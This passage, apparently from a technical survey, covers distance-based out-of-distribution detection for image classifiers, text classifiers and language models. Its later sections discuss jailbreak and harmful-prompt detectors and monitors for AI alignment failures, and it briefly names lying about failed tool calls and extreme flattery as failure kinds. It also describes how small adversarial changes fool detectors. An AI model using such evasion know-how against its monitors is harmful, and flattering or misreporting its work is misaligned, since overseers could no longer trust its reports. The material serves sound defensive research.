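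In one simple demonstration, researchers trained a ResNet-18 on only the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. It classified 95% of test images from these classes correctly. When they gave it photos of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. The network can tell a cat from a truck by its fur or legs, which dogs also have, and it was never trained to tell cats from dogs.

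A network with three classes is an extreme case. One trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet has to learn many more distinctions, including those between dog breeds. To estimate how much information the features still lack, Li and colleagues used two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, and trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar images from those of unfamiliar ones. The classifier learned from the correct labels, which a real detector never has, and was tested on held-out images. It still could not fully separate the two groups on harder sets such as ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any score computed from these features.

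A linear classifier can fail to separate unfamiliar inputs from a known class even when the features distinguish them, because it can only draw a flat boundary. If unfamiliar inputs surrounded the class on all sides, a flat boundary would do no better than chance, while distance to the class mean could separate them perfectly. The classifier's error is also specific to one network's features, and another network may preserve more of the difference between the inputs and the class.

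### Knowing which directions matter

The features often contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but irrelevant directions obscure it. Li and colleagues measured this by finding the directions in which familiar and unfamiliar features together varied most. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC, and computed the Mahalanobis distance from those alone. This raised the distance's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the classifier trained with labels.

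A user could not choose directions this way in practice, because the choice depends on the unfamiliar images. The chosen directions also don't carry over to other images. With a small vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but made it clearly worse on textures and nature photos from iNaturalist.

A one-dimensional example from the same paper shows why no one can know the right choice in advance. The single feature has mean 0 for familiar inputs and mean 2 for unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The table adds a second kind of unfamiliar input, centred on −2, and gives the resulting AUROCs.

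| Score | Unfamiliar inputs around 2 | Unfamiliar inputs around −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the true mean, 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Distance from a point very far to the left | 0.921 | 0.079 |

The prototype that best detects inputs around 2 describes the familiar data very poorly and does far worse than chance at detecting inputs around −2. The true mean detects both groups of inputs moderately well.

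The same conflict appears in real features. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, then gradually replaced the covariance with the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance. The fit to the familiar data got worse, but the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily.

Training with examples of the unknown solves the problem only for inputs similar to those examples. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards, porcupines and a third class, "other", made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans in the "other" class, but it often failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines than with cups or skyscrapers.

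### How far do better features help?

The best reply to this argument is that modern networks learn far more than their final task requires. A network pretrained on a broad collection of images, especially without class labels, may separate cats from dogs even if the final classifier doesn't need to. Distances to the class prototypes can then reflect that difference.

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) trained ResNet-50s and vision transformers on all the classes of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, but left one class or a group of five out of the data used to fit the detector. The network had therefore learned features for the left-out classes, while the detector treated them as unknown. In 20 such tests, the better of Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC between 0.81 and 1.00.

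Results on many practical test sets are also good. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that Mahalanobis++ with EVA02, a large pretrained vision transformer, accepted only 5.8% of OpenImage-O images and 16.9% of NINCO images at the usual threshold.

In Li and colleagues' tests of 12 models, the largest of which was a version of DINOv2, better features clearly helped but did not solve the problem. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of the maximum logit fell from 80% with a ResNet-50 to 45% with the DINOv2 model. But the linear classifier trained with labels still had an AUROC more than 5 points short of perfect, and the best real detector scored well below that. Using unfamiliar images to choose the directions again closed much of the gap.

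Combining features and logits did not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised softmax score. For some models, the sum did better than either score alone on textures, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, which also combines features and logits, was similarly inconsistent. If a familiar and an unfamiliar input have the same features, they also have the same logits, so no combination of the two can separate them.

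Balachandran responds to the paper by Li and colleagues and finds a similar gap in his own tests. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, a linear classifier trained with labels separated CIFAR-10 photos from CIFAR-100 photos with an AUROC of 0.953, while the better of the two distances reached only 0.635. The gap was much smaller for far-OOD inputs, which differ plainly from the known classes. In 18 tests on such inputs, the better distance scored between 0.75 and 1.00. Their argument therefore matters most for near-OOD inputs.

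The hardest test of this kind is Rozumnyi and colleagues' dataset of images that ImageNet's labellers mistook for known classes. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet accepted 80.2% of them as known, even with its best detector. DINOv3, which learned from about 1.7 billion images without class labels, still accepted 64.4%.

The same study also tested eight models that match images with text, scoring each image by how much of its similarity went to the names of known classes. The best output-based scores accepted an average of 77.8% of unfamiliar images as known. Adding the correct names of the 522 unfamiliar classes lowered this to 13.8%. This suggests that the models had mostly learned the necessary distinctions, but that a detector without the names lacked the information to select the relevant ones. Using a language model's guesses at classes similar to each known one, instead of the correct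 names, lowered the figure only to 58.6%.

### Shared backgrounds

An unfamiliar input can also land near a prototype because it shares something incidental with a known class. If most dogs in the training data stand on grass, the dog prototype partly reflects the grass, and a cat on grass will lie close to it. Researchers call such a cue spurious because it correlates with the class in the training data but isn't part of it.

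An invented example with two features shows how a background that correlates with class can distort distances. The animal feature is 1 for dogs and −1 for wolves, and the background feature is 2 for grass and −2 for snow. If 90% of the dogs are on grass and 90% of the wolves are in snow, the class means are $(1, 1.6)$ and $(-1, -1.6)$. A cat on grass, at $(0, 2)$, is 1.08 from the dog mean. A dog in snow, at $(1, -2)$, is 3.6 from the dog mean and 2.04 from the wolf mean. The detector therefore gives the dog a higher unfamiliarity score than the cat, and the nearest-mean classifier classifies the dog as a wolf.

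Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use such mistakes to find the hidden groups within a class. Their method, SPROD, has three stages:

1. Scale the training features to length 1 and compute the class means.
2. Assign every training image to the nearest mean. Within each class, average the correctly classified images to get one prototype, and average the images mistaken for each other class to get further ones.
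3. Reassign each image to the nearest prototype of its own class, then recompute the prototypes.

The score is the distance to the nearest prototype of any class. In the example, if we skip the scaling, dogs get one prototype at $(1, 2)$ and another at $(1, -2)$. The dog in snow is now at distance 0 from its nearest prototype, and the cat on grass is at distance 1. SPROD needs no background labels and has no settings to tune. But it finds groups only through classification errors, so a class whose training images are all classified correctly keeps a single prototype.

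Zohrabi and colleagues compared SPROD with 11 other scores on a pretrained ResNet-50. The table gives the AUROCs of four of the 12.

| Known classes | Unfamiliar images | Softmax | Mahalanobis | k-nearest-neighbour | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds and water birds | The backgrounds without birds | 0.623 | 0.902 | 0.986 | 0.988 |
| People with two hair colours | Bald men | 0.460 | 0.578 | 0.545 | 0.616 |
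| City cars and country cars | The usual surroundings without cars | 0.385 | 0.918 | 0.911 | 0.974 |
| 24 kinds of animal | Two other kinds, on similar backgrounds | 0.797 | 0.629 | 0.797 | 0.821 |
| 100 ImageNet classes | Cues such as bird feeders, without the object | 0.831 | 0.584 | 0.774 | 0.853 |
| Average | | 0.619 | 0.722 | 0.803 | 0.850 |

SPROD had the highest AUROC on all five datasets and the lowest average FPR95, at 49.1% against 58.4% for the k-nearest-neighbour score. But on three datasets, its lead over the next best method was at most 0.2 points. Its main advantage is consistency, since a different method came second on nearly every dataset. It also did better than the others on the images of bald men, but it still accepted 93.7% of them, little better than chance.

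Distances beat the softmax probability by a wide margin only on the datasets with two classes. With 24 or 100 classes, softmax was within about 2 points of SPROD and at least as good as the two older distances. This may be because a background is less useful as a shortcut when many classes share it.

Zohrabi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning the network on the known birds generally made detection worse, especially for distance scores. This fits Li and colleagues' argument. If water predicts "water bird" nearly as well as the bird does, training on these labels rewards the network for relying on the water.

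### Images altered to fool the detector

Lee and colleagues designed their multi-layer Mahalanobis method to detect adversarial images as well as unfamiliar ones. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it detected four kinds of adversarial attack with AUROCs between 0.916 and 0.999. When they tuned it only on the simplest attack, it still scored between 0.781 and 0.989 on the other three.

These alterations targeted only the classifier. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) showed that small changes aimed at the detector could easily fool the leading detection methods of the time. They recovered much of the lost performance by training on altered versions of both familiar and background images, which improved AUROC by 58.4% on CIFAR-10 and 46.6% on CIFAR-100.

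Larger pretrained models still had this weakness. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, used a large vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 photos as the unfamiliar images. He altered 128 of these photos to make each detector rate them as familiar, changing no colour value by more than 1/255 of its range. The last row of the table uses CLIP instead, which compares each image with the names of the familiar and unfamiliar classes.

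| Score | AUROC, original photos | AUROC, altered photos |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| CLIP with class names | 0.947 | below 0.10 |

The altered photos usually looked more familiar than genuine CIFAR-100 photos by every score except the relative distance. The relative distance performed best on these photos, but its advantage was smaller on house numbers, where the altered images reduced its result to 0.432 and that of the plain distance to 0.345.

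Averaging the scores of two networks also helped, giving an AUROC on altered photos of 0.687 for the plain distance and 0.786 for the relative one. Restricting the changes to the original 32 by 32 pixels, instead of the enlarged 384 by 384 version, made the largest difference. The AUROC was then 0.931 for the plain distance and 0.901 for the relative one. Fort used one simple procedure throughout, so a more thorough one could lower all these figures.

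*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) reports that all 16 detectors it tested performed inadequately against adversarial images. Detectors tended to do well on either adversarial or natural images but rarely on both.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) studied large changes to images that don't alter the network's correct label. In a pilot, five people recognised only 8% of the most heavily altered CIFAR-10 images, while a ResNet-18 still classified all of them correctly with nearly 100% confidence. At thresholds that flag 5% of ordinary images, softmax and energy scores flagged none of the altered images, while Mahalanobis distance flagged all of them, compared with only 70% of house-number images.

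This success depended on altering the images without regard to the distance. When Borji took the distance into account, the share of altered images that Mahalanobis distance flagged fell from 100% to 0%, although the images had changed just as much and the network still classified them correctly. A second detector fitted to different data also flagged none. On a small vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance had flagged only 43% to 50% before this adjustment.

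A nearest-neighbour score based on cosine similarity never flagged the altered images, even when the alterations weren't designed to evade the detector, so their feature vectors must have pointed in fairly ordinary directions. Mahalanobis distance probably detected unusual vector lengths or small deviations in directions where the training data hardly vary.

### How far can a small change move the score?

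A guarantee is possible if the network limits how quickly its features change. Suppose that, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the distance between their features is at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs:

$$\|z(x')-z(x)\| \le L\,\|x'-x\|$$

This is called a Lipschitz bound. By the triangle inequality, the distance to a fixed prototype $\mu_k$ cannot change by more than the features move:

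$$\Big|\,\|z(x')-\mu_k\|-\|z(x)-\mu_k\|\,\Big| \le \|z(x')-z(x)\| \le L\,\|x'-x\|$$

Since this holds for every prototype, it also holds for the distance to the nearest one. If an unfamiliar input has a score $s$ above the threshold $\lambda$, no change shorter than $(s-\lambda)/L$ can get it accepted.

A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each of them by 1/255 moves the image a distance of 0.22. If an input has a score of 3.08 and the threshold is 2.7, the margin is 0.38. With $L = 1$, this change can lower the score by at most 0.22, so the detector still rejects the input. With $L = 2$, it could lower the score by up to 0.43, which is more than the margin, so rejection is no longer guaranteed.

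For deep networks, the provable value of $L$ can be too large to be useful. A residual layer whose added part stretches distances by a factor of at most 0.9 can stretch them by a factor of 1.9 in total, and ten such layers can stretch them by a factor of 613. The bound would allow the score to change by 133. The real change may be much smaller, but the bound does not guarantee that. Shrinking all the features would lower $L$, but it would shrink the margin by the same factor.

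The bound also doesn't prevent an unfamiliar input from landing near a known class by accident. The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks placed unaltered photos of dogs near cats.

For Mahalanobis distance, the guarantee is weaker whenever some direction has a small variance. If the smallest variance is $\lambda_{\min}$, dividing each main direction by its standard deviation can stretch a feature movement by up to $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$, so the bound becomes

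$$|s(x')-s(x)| \le \frac{L}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\,\|x'-x\|$$

where $s$ is the distance itself, not its square.

For example, an unfamiliar input might deviate from the prototype by 1 in a direction with a standard deviation of 1, and by 0.1 in a second direction with a standard deviation of 0.01. Its Mahalanobis distance is $\sqrt{1^2+10^2} \approx 10.05$. Moving the features by 0.1 along the second direction removes that deviation and lowers the distance to 1. The same movement lowers the Euclidean distance only from 1.005 to 1.

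Measurements by Balachandran suggest that real detectors can depend heavily on such directions. He split the squared Mahalanobis distance between the average familiar input and the average unfamiliar input into contributions from each direction. In four tests, 9% to 27% of it came from directions that accounted for at most 0.5% of the squared Euclidean distance. Moving the features by only 7% of the Euclidean distance between the two averages could therefore remove up to a quarter of the squared Mahalanobis distance. His features summarised how a network responds when parts of it are switched off, so the proportions may differ for ordinary features.

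Adding a constant to every variance limits the stretch and strengthens the guarantee. It also makes the score more like Euclidean distance, which improved detection of ImageNet-OOD for Li and colleagues. But it may worsen detection of inputs such as house numbers, which Kamoi and Kobayashi detected mostly through directions with little variance.

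## Does the method carry over to language models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. The method applies unchanged to text classifiers because they also have a fixed list of classes. A model that writes text has no such list, so researchers have to choose other reference points, such as typical documents, correct answers or safe prompts, and the meaning of a large distance depends on which they choose.

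### Text classifiers

A virtual assistant sorts each request into one of the actions it supports, called intents, and should reject requests for anything else. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a transformer pretrained on text, on three datasets of such requests. They then compared the softmax score with the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

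| Dataset | Softmax: FPR95 | Mahalanobis: FPR95 | Softmax: AUROC | Mahalanobis: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 (150 intents) | 12.5% | 7.3% | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| ROSTD (12 intents) | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS (some of its 7 intents) | 18.2% | 11.2% | 0.953 | 0.976 |

These results were the state of the art in 2021, but they depended on the network. With a small convolutional network on SNIPS, the distance did worse than softmax (AUROC 0.871 against 0.937).

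After fine-tuning, RoBERTa's features were arranged much like those in neural collapse. The class means were nearly perpendicular to each other and almost equal in length, and the cosine between a request and its own class mean averaged 0.96. Unfamiliar requests stood out mainly in the directions where familiar ones hardly vary. Euclidean distance, which gives those directions no extra weight, did far worse. The distance to a single overall mean did about as well as the distance to the class means, as Kamoi and Kobayashi had found with house numbers.

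The hardest requests to reject were again those close to a known class. For example, CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector wrongly accepted requests to read one.

Podolskiy and colleagues represented each request by the final layer's vector for a marker at the start of the text. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2022) instead averages over all tokens (words or pieces of words), over all layers, or over both. The table gives the average AUROC for four RoBERTa classifiers.

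| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.917 |
| Energy | 0.923 |
| Mahalanobis, marker only, final layer | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis, all tokens, final layer | 0.970 |
| Mahalanobis, marker only, all layers | 0.974 |
| Mahalanobis, all tokens, all layers | 0.993 |

Most of the gain came from detecting differences in style. For a classifier that judges whether short reviews are positive, averaging raised the AUROC from 0.699 to 0.976 on longer reviews from another dataset. For news articles on new topics, the AUROC rose only from 0.834 to 0.838. The averaged vectors also carried more information about sentence length, which a simple classifier could predict from them with 91% accuracy, up from 49%. As with the multi-layer distance on medical images, this sensitivity helps only if the detector should flag covariate shift.

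### Reference points for a model that writes

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, replaced the class prototypes with one mean and covariance for a model's inputs and another for its outputs. Their main example is PEGASUS, a summarisation model that they fine-tuned on BBC news:

1. Run 10,000 training articles through the model and average the vectors of each article's tokens in the last layer of the encoder, the part that reads the text.
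2. Do the same for the reference summaries in the last layer of the decoder, the part that writes.
3. Fit one Gaussian to the article vectors and one to the summary vectors.
4. Score a new article, or the summary that the model writes for it, by its squared Mahalanobis distance to the matching mean.

They also computed the relative distance, with the background Gaussian fitted to general web text.

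The obvious alternative is perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model was about each token $y_t$ of its output, given the input $x$ and the tokens before it:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right)$$

Like the softmax score, it uses only output probabilities. The table gives AUROCs for detecting other kinds of text.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail news | Other news | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
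|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Input distance | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Input distance, relative | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Output distance | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Output distance, relative | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

CNN and Daily Mail articles looked more familiar by perplexity than the BBC articles the model had trained on. One common failure suggests why: the model summarized some CNN articles with only "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like this can be easy to predict token by token even when it is useless as a summary. The output distance can detect it because it is very different from a real BBC summary.

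In English–French translation, the relative input distance had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97 on eight of nine test sets, while perplexity's AUROC never exceeded 0.66. The exception was legal text, at 0.389. Nearly half of its distinct words also occurred in the training data, so it may not have been very unfamiliar.

Averaging over tokens can also hide unfamiliar text, as *AP-OOD* (2026) points out. A text whose two tokens have the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ has the same average as one with the vectors $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, so no distance between averages can separate them. *AP-OOD* replaces the plain average with a learned weighting of the tokens.

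### Deciding when to abstain

A summary of an unfamiliar article may still be good, so a system that rejects every unfamiliar input gives up useful output. Ren and colleagues therefore asked people to rate summaries from four sources and measured how closely each score's ranking of the summaries matched the ratings. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

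| Score | BBC articles only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Output distance, relative | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Among familiar articles, the distance is almost unrelated to summary quality, while perplexity is somewhat predictive of it. On chat dialogues, perplexity's correlation with quality falls to 0.068. The distance is useful when inputs come from different sources because the model writes worse summaries of text unlike its training data.

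Perplexity and distance have different scales, so Ren and colleagues added their percentile ranks. A summary at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 95th for distance gets a total of 115, and the system withholds the summaries with the highest totals. As they raised the share of withheld summaries, the system first withheld those of Reddit stories and dialogues. It kept nearly all the news summaries until it was withholding about 30% of all summaries.

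### Unreliable answers, token by token

A general chat model answers questions on almost anything, and its training data is usually secret. This leaves no obvious set of familiar texts to measure from. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, use the model's own correct answers instead:

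1. Collect the model's answers to questions with known solutions, and keep the good ones.
2. At each layer, compute the mean and covariance of the vectors of all tokens in those answers.
3. For a new answer, compute each token's squared Mahalanobis distance at each layer and average over the tokens.
4. Combine the layers' averages and the answer's probability in a linear regression, which has learned from other graded answers to predict quality.

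The tests covered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets. A single distance for the whole answer, as in the summarisation work, usually ranked answers no better than chance. The next table shows results for Llama with the token-level method, using relative distances. A score of 0 is equivalent to rejecting answers at random, and 1 to rejecting them in the ideal order. SAPLMA is a small neural network that predicts from the model's internal vectors whether an answer is true.

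| Dataset | Answer probability | SAPLMA | Token distances and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.405 | 0.481 | 0.816 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 0.380 | 0.598 | 0.642 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.277 | 0.112 | 0.353 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.687 | 0.522 | 0.702 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.582 | 0.388 | 0.542 |
| CNN summaries, factual consistency | 0.096 | 0.179 | 0.016 |

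The method added 5% to 8% to the running time. Methods that sample several answers and compare them added at least 315%, though one did slightly better on TriviaQA (0.714).

The method's accuracy depends heavily on having graded answers to similar questions. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it only on other datasets, its score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.353 to 0.122, well below the score from using the answer's probability instead. Its score on MMLU fell to 0.681, which was still far above the score from using the answer's probability.

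This no longer measures only unfamiliarity, because both the reference points and the regression depend on which answers were right. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) recommends reading ordinary Mahalanobis scores as signs of familiarity rather than of confidence in the answer. A popular misconception, for instance, may be familiar but wrong.

### Safe and harmful prompts

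Chat models also need protection against harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's safety training. Researchers use distances for this in several ways that sound alike but measure different things. The next table lists invented distances from each prompt to the nearest safe prototype and the nearest harmful one. Any distance above 3 counts as large.

| Prompt | Distance to safe | Distance to harmful | Which is nearer? | Is the nearer one close? | Is the safe one close? |
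|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 1 | 5 | Safe | Yes | Yes |
| Known attack | 5 | 1 | Harmful | Yes | No |
| New kind of attack | 8 | 10 | Safe | No | No |

The last two columns measure how unfamiliar a prompt is, relative to all known prompts or to safe ones only. Checking which prototype is nearer only sorts prompts into two known kinds.

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, built a detector of the first type, JDPI. They trained a separate text encoder to pull prompts with the same label together, then clustered each kind to get several prototypes. With $d_h$ and $d_b$ as the cosine distances to the nearest harmful and benign prototypes, the probability that a prompt is harmful is

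$$p(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{(d_h-d_b)/T}}$$

As with any softmax over distances, a prompt far from everything can still get a confident verdict of "safe".

On three benchmarks, JDPI's AUROC was 0.986, 0.990 and 0.877. A linear classifier on the same features scored 0.987, 0.991 and 0.894, so the prototypes reduced the need for labelled data but did not improve detection. Llama Guard 3, a public safety classifier, scored 0.68 to 0.73, but Qiu and Li had not adapted it to these datasets. When they applied both of their detectors to new datasets, JDPI was 1.6 points more accurate on average. It raised fewer false alarms than the linear classifier (33% against 47%) but missed more harmful inputs (26% against 17%).

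*TrajGuard* (2026) also compares distances to benign and malicious prompts, but measures them inside the chat model while it generates a response. The timing may matter for models that reason before they answer. In three such models, including GPT-oss-20B, *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that benign and malicious prompts partly overlapped before the reasoning began and separated much better just before the final answer.

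*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) keeps one mean for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts, and flags any prompt that is far from both. This is the original prototype method with two classes, and it would flag the new kind of attack in the table.

### Using safe prompts only

A detector built from only safe prompts needs no examples of attacks, which is attractive because attackers keep inventing new ones. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) models about 40,000 ordinary instructions using three text encoders. Its method, T3, checks how a new prompt fits among its nearest neighbours instead of measuring distance to prototypes. The better of T3's two versions had an AUROC of 0.994 on OffensEval, a set of offensive social-media posts, but only 0.728 on BeaverTails and 0.679 on XSTest. DuoGuard, a classifier trained on harmful examples, reached 0.853 on BeaverTails and 0.842 on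 XSTest.

The high scores may partly reflect differences in genre. The safe examples were instructions to an assistant, so a detector could do well on OffensEval by recognising social-media posts, whether offensive or not. Relative Mahalanobis distance did poorly throughout, with AUROCs of 0.357 on BeaverTails and 0.373 on XSTest.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, come closer to the original method by using the chat model's own internal vectors. A sparse autoencoder first rewrites each vector as a much longer list $z$ that is mostly zeros. They group the safe prompts into clusters and measure the distance to the nearest cluster mean $\mu_c$, keeping only the features that are most often active:

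$$s(x) = \|m \odot (z-\mu_c)\|_1$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for kept features and 0 for the rest. The table compares AUROCs with those of a linear classifier that was also trained on unsafe examples.

| Model | Cluster distance | Mahalanobis | Classifier with unsafe examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.913 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.900 | 0.843 | 0.990 |
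| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.901 | 0.983 |

The distances work well without any unsafe examples, but the labelled classifier is clearly better on every model. Its lead may shrink on new kinds of attack, since *False Sense of Security* (2025) argues that such classifiers generalise poorly.

The method has had few tests on current models so far. Measuring distances inside a model requires access to its internal vectors, so outside researchers mostly test models with public weights. Gemma 4 26B is the largest one covered here. T3 and JDPI avoid this limit by using separate encoders, but their distances reflect how the encoder represents a prompt, which may differ from how the chat model represents it.

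### When harmful text looks more typical than safe text

Distance from safe text can even rank harmful text as *more* familiar. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) used features that summarise how the internal vectors of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, change from layer to layer. On a hate-speech dataset, distance from ordinary posts had an AUROC of 0.444, worse than the 0.5 expected by chance, while a classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features.

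The reason is that a group's average distance depends on its spread as well as its position. If the safe texts have mean $\mu$ and inverse covariance $P$, and another group has mean $\nu$ and covariance $C$, that group's average squared distance is

$$(\nu-\mu)^\top P(\nu-\mu) + \text{tr}(PC)$$

Suppose the first term, the distance to the group's centre, is 0 for safe texts and 1 for hateful ones, and the second term, the spread, is 9 for safe texts and 6 for hateful ones. The hateful texts then average 7 and the safe ones 9, even though the hateful group's centre is farther away. Saghir found this pattern in the real data. When he gave both groups the same spread, the AUROC rose to 0.545. The same change lowered the AUROC for spam detection from 0.742 to 0.636, because spam was more spread out than ordinary messages.

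Text length can make a detector look better than it is. Another distance-based score in the same study detected spam with an AUROC of 0.919, but its AUROC fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared messages of similar length.

### Adding distance to a safety classifier

A distance measure may work better as a supplement to a safety classifier than as a replacement, because unfamiliar prompts are often harmless and harmful prompts are often familiar. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lying about failed tool calls, then tested whether the classifiers could detect those failures.

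At a threshold that flags few ordinary safe conversations, a classifier alone caught 39% of the failures on average. Adding Mahalanobis distance and perplexity raised this to 45%, a larger gain than came from using a classifier with 20 times as many parameters. The combined monitor can also flag harmless but unusual conversations, so the benchmark includes safe conversations translated into Swahili to measure these false alarms.
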